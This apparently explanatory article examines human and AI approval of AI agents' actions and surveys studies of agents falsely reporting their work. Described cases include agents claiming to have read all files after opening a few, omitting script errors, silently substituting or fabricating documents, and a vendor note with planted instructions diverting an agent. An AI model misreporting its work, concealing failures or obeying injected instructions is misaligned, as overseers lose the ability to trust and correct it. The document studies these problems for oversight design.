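# AI agents that write the justification for their own approval

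## Dual control and the independent check

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by acting on other software as well as by writing text. Most current agents are built around a large language model. A user asks for something, such as reconciling last month's invoices or repairing a fault in a program, and the agent works in steps. It reads a file or runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. It takes each action through a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its parameters, such as the directory to delete or the address to write to. The model produces only the request. A surrounding program, called the harness, executes it, returns the result to the model and records both the call and the result in a log called the trace.

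The harness runs most tool calls without asking permission and stops at an approval point for the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run immediately and are logged. Medium-risk actions trigger a notice, and the user has a short window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel. Actions that are costly, risky or impossible to undo wait until the user approves, rejects or modifies them. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how such a wait works in a business system. The system saves the tool's name, its parameters and a risk assessment, sends a request to the designated approver and suspends that line of work, though the agent may work on other tasks in the meantime. If the approver accepts, the system runs exactly the saved call, so the parameters cannot change after approval. If the approver rejects the call, the agent receives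 the reason.

A second kind of approval point comes at the end of a job, when the agent reports that it has finished and somebody has to decide whether to accept the work. In both cases, the acting agent does the work or proposes the action, and the approver, who may be a person or another AI model, decides. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which concerns coding agents, the approver is a language model. It reads the user's task, the session history, the raw command and a report of the command's effects, then answers ALLOW or BLOCK with its confidence and a short reason.

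*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists six ways in which approval designs differ, including what triggers the request, which answers the user can give, and how much information about the action the approver gets when deciding. A case from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows why that information matters. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. During the task, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which divert it from what the user asked. It then requests permission to send a file, report.csv, to the auditor. The auditor is the right recipient, and the user did ask for a report. Sending the file would break the user's instruction, but the approver cannot see this from the pending action without knowing what went into the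 file.

### Two people and one payment

Banks faced the same problem with human staff. Suppose a customer asks her bank to wire $48,500 to a supplier. One clerk enters the order, and a second employee must verify it before the bank's system sends it. Requiring one party to prepare an action and a different party to verify it before it takes effect is called dual control, or maker-checker. The FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), the US deposit insurer's guide for its bank examiners, describes settlement over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment network, as immediate, final and irrevocable for any sum under a billion dollars. Its examiners therefore look for separate people to grant access, originate payments and approve them, and for reconciliation against independent sources of information. The NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls* (2017), written for examiners of US credit unions, has a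 third employee do the reconciliation where there are enough staff, and lets a board member approve transfers at a small credit union.

The US standards institute NIST gives the general form of these rules in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Control AC-5, separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify duties that different people must hold and to set access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. The separation is meant to make it difficult for anyone to abuse their privileges without an accomplice. Control AC-3(2), dual authorization or "two-person control", requires two authorised individuals to approve a designated command before it executes. NIST suggests rotating this duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

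Both controls specify who must agree, but not what the second person must look at, so an approver who has looked at nothing can fully satisfy them.

Bank examiners had gone further than this by 2003. The FFIEC's *FedLine* (2003), a booklet from the council of US bank regulators, covers the PC software that banks then used to send Fedwire payments. As expected, it has rules about who can do what. The recommended setting bars anyone who entered or altered a transfer from verifying it, and each employee should have only one user ID, because someone with two could enter a payment under one and verify it under the other. But the software also let the bank choose which fields of the payment the second operator had to retype. If the bank chose none, the second operator gave only "sight verification", which means looking at the entry and releasing it. The FFIEC recommended retyping at least the dollar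 amount, and considered that each additional field strengthened dual control.

Suppose the clerk in the example typed $84,500 instead of $48,500. An operator who verifies by sight sees a well-formed payment to a known supplier for a plausible sum. An operator who must type the amount from the customer's order, rather than from the screen, enters $48,500, and the two figures don't match. Both procedures use two people and produce two sign-offs, but only the second procedure is likely to catch the error.

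### What makes a check independent

The re-keying operator obtains the source facts herself, reaches a result from them, and only then compares her result with the first person's. A check that follows these steps is an independent check. Hospitals have worked out the idea in more detail than banks because nurses and pharmacists check each other's drug doses many times a day.

The standard guidance is *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation. In its chemotherapy example, a pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, prepares the syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then calculates the dose again from the order and compares her result with the syringe. ISMP Canada asks the second person to calculate "from scratch", without knowing the method or result of the first calculation. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*,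 a systematic review, adds that the second nurse should not look at the first nurse's verification until she has finished her own.

Suppose a drug is ordered at 75 mg per square metre of body surface for a patient whose surface area is 1.8 square metres, so the right dose is 135 mg. The pharmacist mistypes the surface area as 2.8, then prepares and labels 210 mg. A nurse who calculates the dose from the order gets 135 mg, sees 210 mg on the label and stops. But if the pharmacist hands her the syringe and says "this is 210 mg, can you check it?", the easiest way to answer is to read the label, which also gives 210 mg. She is then checking whether the label matches what he said rather than what the dose should be, and she misses the mistake because he made it before he wrote the label. ISMP similarly warns that "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" is not a check, because the request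 tells the checker what to find. The WA Health *Independent Double Check Poster*, from Western Australia's health service, suggests that the nurse ask a colleague to check that she has the correct medication and dose for the patient, without naming either.

If a share *e* of doses contains an error and a second check catches a share *d* of those errors, then a share *e*(1 − *d*) of doses will still be wrong. ISMP cites detection rates of up to 95%, which would reduce an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Other studies in ISMP's table found much lower rates. In a simulated sepsis case, double-checking nurses caught 33% of dosing errors, compared with 9% for single-checking nurses. A 33% detection rate would reduce the same 10% error rate only to 6.7%. Another simulation tested whether a second nurse would notice that a drug was about to go to the wrong patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors when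 their checklist did not prompt them to verify the patient's identifiers, and 80% when it did.

Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The observers recorded whether each double check was independent or "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that might influence the other. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses performed 36 of these checks (1.0%) independently. Another 92.5% were primed, and 6.5% were incomplete or never took place. For these doses, double-checking had no significant association with errors (odds ratio 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.21). Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

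Thirty-six independent checks are too few to support a conclusion about independent checking, so the result is about primed checks, and it is observational. However, when policy left the decision to the nurses and they chose to double-check, errors were less likely (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check because she is unsure gets a more attentive one, but the figures are not enough to confirm that, because the nurses chose which doses to check. The wider literature does not settle the question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found insufficient evidence that double checks are better than single checks, and only three of the studies it covered reported how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

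So the case for independence rests more on the mechanism than on outcome data, and the mechanism seems sound for slips like the one with 2.8. It is weaker for errors that come from outside the person, because two checkers who rely on the same source are not fully independent. ISMP points out that a badly designed label or an unclear order can mislead the second checker just as it misled the first, however separately they work.

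*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, attributes the spread of primed checks to a rule that two nurses must sign. The nurses were short of staff and time, so they settled on a procedure that produced two signatures, which the researchers judged "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process when the same dose had been right on Wednesday.

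### What an agent writes for its approver

When the acting agent is an AI system, the approver can usually read text that the agent wrote. Any such text is called the agent's account here, and there are three kinds.

A rationale comes before the action and argues for it. An agent that wants to delete a database table might write, "No service has read this table since March and a backup exists, so removing it is safe." Someone could look up the first two claims, but the third, that removal is safe, is a judgement the approver has to make.

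A test report gives the result of a measurement, such as "All 212 tests pass, including six new ones for the date parser." The report can be true even if the parser is broken, because the agent may have written the six tests itself or chosen which tests to run.

A status claim comes after the work and states what the agent did: "I migrated all 4,000 customer records and confirmed that the totals match." The trace may be enough to check such a claim. If it contains no call that compared the totals, the claim is false, even if the totals do match. By then the migration has already happened, and the approver is deciding whether anyone looks further.

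An approver who starts from any of these texts is like the nurse who hears "this is 210 mg". Both are given the answer before they work it out themselves, by the party whose work they are checking. But the approver's check is harder. The nurse has the order within reach and can redo the sum in minutes, while redoing several hours of an agent's work would take most of the time the agent saved, and the source facts may be in files that the approval screen does not show.

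### The argument

These observations add up to an argument against relying on approvals of this kind:

1. An approval protects only if the approver approves bad actions less often than good ones.
2. The approver relies mainly on the acting agent's account.
3. That account reads much the same whether the work is good or bad.
4. The approver cannot tell the difference from the account alone.

So the approval adds little protection.

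Premise 1 is close to a definition. Let *p* be the share of proposed actions that are bad, *g* the share of good actions that the approver lets through, and *b* the share of bad ones. Among approved actions, the bad share is then

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

If an approver passes bad and good proposals at the same rate (*b* = *g*), the share of bad actions among those approved is *p*, the same as among those proposed. For example, if 5% of proposals are bad and the approver passes 95% of both good and bad ones, 5% of the approved actions are bad. If the approver passes only 20% of the bad ones, that share falls to about 1.1%. An approver who refuses half of all proposals at random stops half the bad actions, but the user could get the same result by running the agent half as often.

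The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. If the approver decides from the text alone, the gap between *g* and *b* cannot exceed the largest difference, over every feature a text might have, in how often good work and bad work produce texts with that feature. Suppose 30% of accounts of bad work mention a failed step, against 5% of accounts of good work, and the texts are otherwise alike. Then the gap cannot exceed 25 percentage points, even with a perfect reader. Premise 4 concerns the actual reader, who may be hurried or may trust the agent, and who will generally do worse than that limit. It also assumes that the approver has no easy way to test what the text claims.

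This conclusion is only about the protection an approval provides. An approval can still record who took responsibility, and ISMP notes that many hospital staff see sharing responsibility as the main purpose of a double check.

Anyone who wants approvals to provide protection has to deny one of the last three premises, and each denial leads to a different remedy. Denying premise 2 means showing the approver something other than the agent's account, which could be the trace or independent evidence. Evidence is independent if the acting agent did not write, select or alter it, and did not choose the conditions under which it was produced. Standards for auditing and software provenance deal with similar evidence, and the system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* records tool events without relying on what the agent wrote about them.

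Someone who rejects premise 3 would say that agents report honestly, or that developers can train them to. An agent's account of bad work would then disclose the failure, so it would read differently from an account of good work, and the approver could keep relying on the text.

The agent can avoid this problem through premise 4 by writing an account whose claims the approver can test with much less effort than redoing the work. "A backup exists" gives the approver nothing specific to check. If the agent also says where the backup is, when it ran, and which command would restore one row from it, the approver can check the claim in a minute.

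## False reports of completed work and how often agents make them

Researchers can measure whether an agent's account reads much the same after good and bad work by comparing what the agent wrote with a log of what it did. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with coding agents, whose work consists largely of tool calls that a harness can record.

### What counts as an overclaim

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a user asked an agent, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5, to vet 240 files of mathematical proofs. The agent opened one file, then reported that it had read all 240 in full. The paper defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The context is the text the model works from,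 including the results of its tool calls. The agent's trace holds the same results, so it also contradicts the claim.

Under this definition, an agent overclaims when it reports more work than it did, regardless of how good the work is. An agent that reads 239 proofs and claims to have read 240 has overclaimed, even if it happens to find every error. If an agent reads 60 and tells the user so, it has not overclaimed, even if it did a poor job.

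It also separates overclaims from hallucinations, which are false or invented statements about the world or the material the user supplied. Someone has to search the mathematical literature to find out that a theorem the agent cited does not exist, but the trace alone shows whether the agent opened a file it claims to have opened.

An agent overclaims when it reports work it didn't do, even if the mistake is honest. For example, it might lose track during a long job and write that it read "all 240" files because its summary of its own progress was wrong. If it does open all 240 files but overlooks a faulty step and reports that every proof is sound, the report is wrong but isn't an overclaim, because the agent did the reading it claimed.

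An agent can also mislead by omission, leaving out the work it skipped without saying anything flatly false. In another run on the same task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 21 of the 240 files and wrote that it had "cross-checked" the 240 files against the minutes of a seminar. A reader would probably assume it had read them all, though it never said so.

People usually understand a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false but wants the listener to believe. Some overclaims may be lies, but establishing this would require knowing what the agent believed when it wrote them, and the trace does not record that.

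The trace can still prove the sentence false, whether the agent lied or made a mistake. In these tests an agent can read a file only through a tool call, so if no tool result in the trace contains any text from 239 of the files, the agent did not read them.

This works only if the log is complete. Some agents start other agents, called subagents, to do part of a job, and the harness may store the subagents' calls separately. Smyth and colleagues therefore merged those records before counting.

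A log can refute a claim only if the claim concerns something the log records. In a side test, a model received a single defective proof and a request for the usual sign-off. In some runs, it certified the proof, restated the faulty step in a corrected form, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The log cannot refute that claim because it shows that the file entered the model's context but not how carefully the model examined it.

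### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks, to find out how often agents overclaim on ordinary work. Three tasks concern code: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing a cloud infrastructure configuration (100 files) and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two concern text: reviewing the set of 240 proofs and planning a software team's next period of work from 519 backlog documents. The agent delivers a one-page brief and is asked in the prompt to report how it scoped its review.

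Every task is feasible, and no tool is broken. The largest set of files takes up 76% of the smallest context window among the eight proprietary models tested, so those models did not skip files for lack of room. The proprietary models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and each ran in its maker's own command-line program. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's program, Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

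The measure of reading is lenient. A file counts as touched if a tool result contains at least one line that appears in no other file, so a keyword search that returns one such line from a 300-line file gives the agent credit for the whole file. A run is complete if the agent touched every file, which a program checks from the trace without any judgement by a model. In 17.8% of the complete runs, agents read less than half of the lines.

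For the incomplete runs, an AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) read the agent's final reply and saved report, along with a list of the files the agent had and had not touched. The judge labeled the report an admission if the agent disclosed that its review was partial, an omission if the agent did not disclose the gap, and an explicit overclaim if the agent claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading.

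| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, admission | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, omission | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%), and in 622 of those (80.4%) the report was misleading. That rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Models differed more in how they misled than in how often. Opus 5 produced 36 explicit overclaims and no omissions, while xAI's Grok-4.6 produced 8 explicit overclaims and 54 omissions. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

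The labels depend on the judge, so Smyth and colleagues had it label each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight labels matched in 91.1% of the runs. In 43 of the other 69, the labels varied only between omission and explicit overclaim, which does not affect the total number of misleading reports. This measures the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy, though the task is fairly easy because the judge already has the list of untouched files.

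Smyth and colleagues tested whether unread files matter to the user, since a good reviewer may skip files on purpose and a brief based on a search could still cover everything important. They planted between one and four defects in each set of files before any agent ran. In the payments service, for example, one function checked the caller's permission for only the first account in a batch. In a second judgement, an AI then determined whether the agent's report identified each defect.

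Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of defects (720 of 1,237), about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file (32.4%, or 342 of 1,055). The likely reason is that agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, but only 1.8% of the others.

The ratio of 1.8 pools five tasks of different difficulty, so part of it may come from which tasks produce overclaims. Pooling also helps explain why the agents in the table that admitted a gap missed the most defects, since admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were harder to detect. Even agents that touched every file missed almost a third of the defects.

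#### When agents delegate the reading

If false reports come from unfinished work, getting agents to finish more of the work might reduce them. Smyth and colleagues tested this with 1,200 further runs on six Claude and GPT models. They required the agent to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents in half of the runs and prohibited this in the other half.

Delegating to subagents raised the share of complete runs from 43.0% to 67.5% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. But when a review was incomplete, the report was misleading more often, in 93.8% of cases compared with 80.7% without subagents. Explicit overclaims among incomplete reviews fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, so the increase came from omissions. Perhaps a main agent that receives only summaries has no record of which files its subagents skipped, but the experiment did not test that.

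Users were still better off overall. Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31% because far fewer reviews were incomplete, but the remaining gaps were harder to detect from the report.

#### How far the rates carry

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review hard. They used large sets of files, nested folders and defects whose evidence lay in several places, partly because simpler sets did not reliably elicit the behaviour. The 67.9% and 80.4% are therefore rates for long, tedious reviews, and an agent that edits three files may do much better. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, though the prompts were neutral and contained no test-like wording.

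### Reports from real coding sessions

SWE-chat is a collection of conversations between coding agents and developers who worked on public software projects and agreed to publish their logs. The tasks came up in the developers' work and were not designed for a study. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat and took one work report from each, for a total of 435. One author compared every report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

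A claim counts as "unfaithful" if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish. In one session, an agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a simulated client and assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. Nothing in the trace contradicted this, but the test had not used the real services, and the plugin hung when the user tried it.

Yang and colleagues built a taxonomy from a separate sample of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They sorted the claims into eleven subtypes within four categories. The category shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

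- **Overstated task success (69.3%).** The agent announces completion or working behaviour that the records do not establish. Nearly half of these claims asserted that a whole piece of work was complete when a required part was missing.
- **Misreported observations (13.3%).** The agent gets a number, an action or a check result wrong. One agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held 10.
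- **Faulty technical explanations (12.4%).** The agent presents a guess about a cause as established, or states a technical rule that is false.
- **Misattributed evidence (8.3%).** The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong file, service or version. One agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check on the previous release.

In a typical case of overstated success, a user asked an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change waiting for a project to accept it. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main copy of the project, while the pull request was linked to the contributor's own copy. The user noticed that the pull request still had conflicts. The agent tried again under another branch name, which didn't help, and only later found the right destination. An approver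 who re-ran the tests would have seen them all pass, because they didn't check whether the pull request had been updated.

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after users challenged a claim. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were 3 turns and 5.57 minutes, and the slowest tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, so they leave out some of the developer's time. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, although some of that dissatisfaction was surely about software that still did not work.

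Both samples have gaps. The category shares cover only problems that somebody caught, and users may catch a missing feature more easily than a wrong explanation. The 37.24% does not depend on complaints, but Yang and colleagues could not judge every claim from the records, and they did not count the undecided ones as unfaithful. They say the figure describes their sample and is not an estimate for all sessions. Developers who publish their logs are also early adopters, and company projects are absent.

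The challenged claims came from an earlier and larger study by Tang and colleagues (2026), *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, which analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in those sessions, according to Smyth and colleagues, and its share grew over time, according to Yang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues identified these problems through developers' corrections and objections in the logs, so their figures leave out false reports that nobody noticed, which matter most for an approver.

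### Tasks that cannot succeed

A different way to test honesty is to make the task impossible and see whether the agent admits it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, did this with 200 tasks and 11 models. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on organisations, where subordinates hide failures from their superiors. Formally, let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. A function Φ gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and upward deception occurs when

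Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

That is, someone who read only the report would think the task had succeeded, but would think it had failed after reading the record. Despite the word "deception", the inequality doesn't involve intent, so it would also hold for a confused agent.

In all five types of task, the honest response was to tell the user about the obstacle. When the file-reading tool was broken, agents answered without reporting the failure in 62.5% of cases, averaged over the 11 models. When the tool worked but the file lacked the necessary information, the figure was 76.4%. When the requested file was unreadable and a similar one was in the same folder, agents used the substitute without telling the user in 53.6% of cases. When there was no tool for downloading a document, they did not mention this in 72.1% of cases.

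In the last type of task, agents were asked for a document that did not exist online. They failed to report this in 60.7% of cases, and in 45.0% they wrote a document themselves and saved it as the real one. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if its reply or the file itself contained any hint that the content was synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-5 often wrote such files but labelled them as synthetic, so it was counted as dishonest in 0% of cases. With a broken file reader, however, it concealed the failure in 62.5% of cases.

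The form of the request strongly affected how often agents left failures unreported. Many of the single-file tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement, the rate of unreported failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and two other models also improved. Telling agents not to guess and to report anomalies reduced the rate from 63.8% to 25.0% for the DeepSeek model and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi-k2. In the conference version of the same work, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) also gave an agent a tool for reporting failure. This reduced unreported failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when the file reader was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing.

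Some of these false reports probably arise because the requested format has no place for "I could not do this". Anyone who designs a completion form for agents could easily add one. The models in this benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

### Agents that build agents

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) give a coding agent a harder job, which is to build, extend or improve another AI agent to meet a customer's written requirements. The coding agent can try its work on a few example cases, and the researchers then test the finished product on cases the coding agent has not seen.

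The researchers audited 61 final reports from two of the three groups of tasks, building and improving. They compared each report with the agent's actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received, and counted a report as unsupported only if those records contradicted it. Failure on the hidden cases did not make a report unsupported, since the agent could not have known about it. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that asserted completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

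In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output for both example cases. The file it delivered might have worked, but it differed from every version the agent had run.

Nine in 40 is a lower rate than the other studies found, but the counting rule is strict, and a report it doesn't count as false may still be of little use to a customer. In the building tasks, 23 reports said the work was complete, and the records did not contradict 17 of them. Only three of all 50 building runs scored above 50 out of 100 on the hidden cases, so at least 14 of those 17 reports came from runs that scored 50 or less.

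In the extension tasks, coding agents delivered a modified agent in 33 runs. In 13 of these, the modified agent also reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted.

### Why the rates do not line up

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading report | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit overclaim | All 1,140 reviews | 35.9% |
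| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-report | Misalignment episodes in real sessions | 22.58% |
| Guo and colleagues | Unreported failure of the file reader | Tasks with a broken file reader | 62.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Completion claim that the records contradict | 40 reports asserting completion | 22.5% |

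The 35.9% and the 37.24% measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that the benchmark agrees with the real world. The benchmark's 35.9% is the share of reviews in which an agent falsely claimed to have read everything, on tasks that researchers had made tedious. The real-world 37.24% is the share of ordinary reports with a fault in any of their claims, including claims that were merely unsupported.

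A report with more claims is more likely to contain an unfaithful one. Yang and colleagues could determine whether 2,356 claims in 409 reports were faithful, or about six claims per report. The accuracy figures they published for FaithDetector, their automatic checker, imply that about 480 of those claims, or about 20%, were unfaithful. In almost the same set of reports, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim.

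These percentages have different denominators. The 80.4% applies only after an agent has left something undone, and the 62.5% only to tasks that nobody could have done as asked. The 22.58% is a share of problems, so it could rise because agents had fewer problems of other kinds. None of these figures is the chance that an agent's next report is false, which depends on the task, the model, and how often the agent finishes the work.

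### The value of a clean report

An approver reading a report that mentions no problem wants to know how likely it is that the work is complete. A final report is called clean here if it discloses no gap or failure, whether or not there was one. OverclaimBench can be used to estimate how often clean reports are true because it contains both complete and incomplete runs of the same tasks, whereas every clean report in a benchmark of impossible tasks is false.

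The judge labelled only the incomplete runs, so this calculation assumes that all 366 complete runs produced clean reports. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 622 also produced clean reports. That makes 988 clean reports, of which 366 (37.0%) came from complete reviews. Since 32.1% of all reviews were complete, a clean report raises an approver's estimate that the review was complete by about five percentage points.

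Bayes' rule expresses the same thing through a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report after complete work divided by its probability after incomplete work:

1 / (622/774) ≈ 1.24.

The odds that a review is complete start at 366 to 774, or 0.47. Multiplying by 1.24, the likelihood ratio for a clean report, raises them to 0.59, a probability of 37.0%. A ratio of 1 would mean that the report gave no information. The calculation assumes that no complete run reported a gap that did not exist, which makes clean reports look more informative. If 5% of the complete runs had done so, the ratio would be 1.18 and the probability 35.9%.

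A clean report is stronger evidence of a complete review from some models than from others. For Claude Opus 5, which admitted its gaps most often, a clean report raises the probability that the review was complete from 39% to 52%. For GPT-5.6-luna, it raises it from 22% to just under 23%. When agents used subagents, 69% of clean reports came from complete reviews, but 67.5% of all reviews with subagents were complete. The report therefore added almost nothing, and the approver could be more confident because the agents did more of the work.

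If agents had admitted the gap in 90% of the incomplete runs instead of 19.6%, only about 77 incomplete runs would have produced a clean report. Complete reviews would then have accounted for 366 of 443 clean reports, about 83%, and the likelihood ratio would have been 10, even though the agents had read no more files. At an admission rate of 50%, complete reviews would have accounted for only 49% of clean reports, so an approver who wants to rely on clean reports needs agents that admit nearly all of their gaps.

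This bears on the premise that a report reads much the same whether the work is good or bad. An approver who accepts every clean report would accept all the complete reviews and 80.4% of the incomplete ones. Two reports from the security audit suggest how hard it would be to do better by reading the wording closely. GPT-5.6-luna read every line of all 100 files, described its work as a "static review of the Flask application" (Flask is a web framework), and listed the areas it covered. GPT-5.6-terra left 25 files unopened, described its work as a "static, source-level review of the Flask application", and gave a similar list. Luna reported all four planted defects, and Terra reported two.

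Admissions are much better evidence. In OverclaimBench, on the same assumption, a report that discloses a gap raises the probability that the review is incomplete from 67.9% to 100%. This is partly a result of the labeling rules, because the judge could label a run an "admission" only if it was incomplete. The audit by Wang and colleagues is less circular, since they checked admissions and claims of success against the same records. They found no contradictions, but with only 21 admissions, that result is compatible with a true contradiction rate of up to about 13%.

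An agent's admission that its work is incomplete is more reliable than its claim to have finished. It can write "I read all 240 files" just as easily after reading one file as after reading all of them. But it has little reason to report a gap when the work is complete, so an admission nearly always comes from incomplete work.

An approver can also use an admission to decide where to look. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and named 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The trace shows that it opened all 74. An approver could send another reviewer straight to those 113 proofs.

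When an agent admits a gap in its work, the rest still needs checking. In the infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 disclosed which groups of files it had only searched. It had opened the file with the planted defect, a disabled fraud alarm, but did not report the defect.

Admissions are also the reports an approver is most likely to send back. If an approver had accepted every clean report in OverclaimBench and returned every admission for more work, 622 of the 988 accepted reviews would have been incomplete.

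## Recorded incidents, their causes and training for honest reports

A benchmark compares every report with a log. In ordinary use nobody does this by default, so a false report is discovered only when somebody has a reason to look, and the evidence for the published cases varies considerably.

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex, its coding agent, sometimes falsely claimed to have finished "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks", as Nolan reports in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (2026). In one example, the user had asked for changes to code that did not exist. OpenAI warned that users might believe critical steps were complete when they were not. There is little doubt that the behaviour occurred, since OpenAI can read its own logs and had nothing to gain by inventing the fault. Nolan does not report how often it happened.

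She also repeats a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files and asked it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent replied that all 80 were done and attached a full report. The user checked and found that it had opened only 11. The story is third-hand, from an unnamed user through Russell, with no published log. Smyth and colleagues recorded agents doing the same thing in tests, which makes the story easy to believe but also means it adds little to their findings.

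Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had more direct knowledge because he ran the agents himself. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes asking an agent to set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent left them out and said the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines. His account is the only evidence he offers, but the errors were in the trace before the agent wrote its report, so anyone who read the script's output would have caught the problem in seconds.

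Another of his cases would have been harder to catch. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a program asynchronous, so that it could start other work while waiting, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and ran no tests. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. That was true, but it concealed that the program had not been converted. When Greenblatt asked directly whether the agent had made the change, it said no.

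None of this shows what an agent knew when it wrote a false sentence. Finding that out requires its chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. OpenAI runs an AI monitor that reads the chain of thought of models its staff use, and it published some of the monitor's summaries in the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to state that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to the monitor, the model knew that it had not done this. When challenged, the model found that the script assigned the known target value, and that the integral cited in the draft had never produced it. The monitor could be wrong about what the model knew, but the script is easier to judge because it assigned the answer instead of calculating it.

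### What developers disclose about their own models

OpenAI grades misbehaviour in coding work from 0 to 4 and gives "overclaiming success" as an example of low-severity misbehaviour. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The low rating makes sense for the direct harm of a false claim, but it is less reassuring for an approver, who may stop checking after reading the claim and let through other faults in the work.

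OpenAI also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often in ChatGPT than GPT-5.5 did. It took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had each model write the next reply, and compared how often a judge model flagged the replies. The simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, although comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error. OpenAI also tested many categories at a loose significance threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so some apparent changes could be due to chance.

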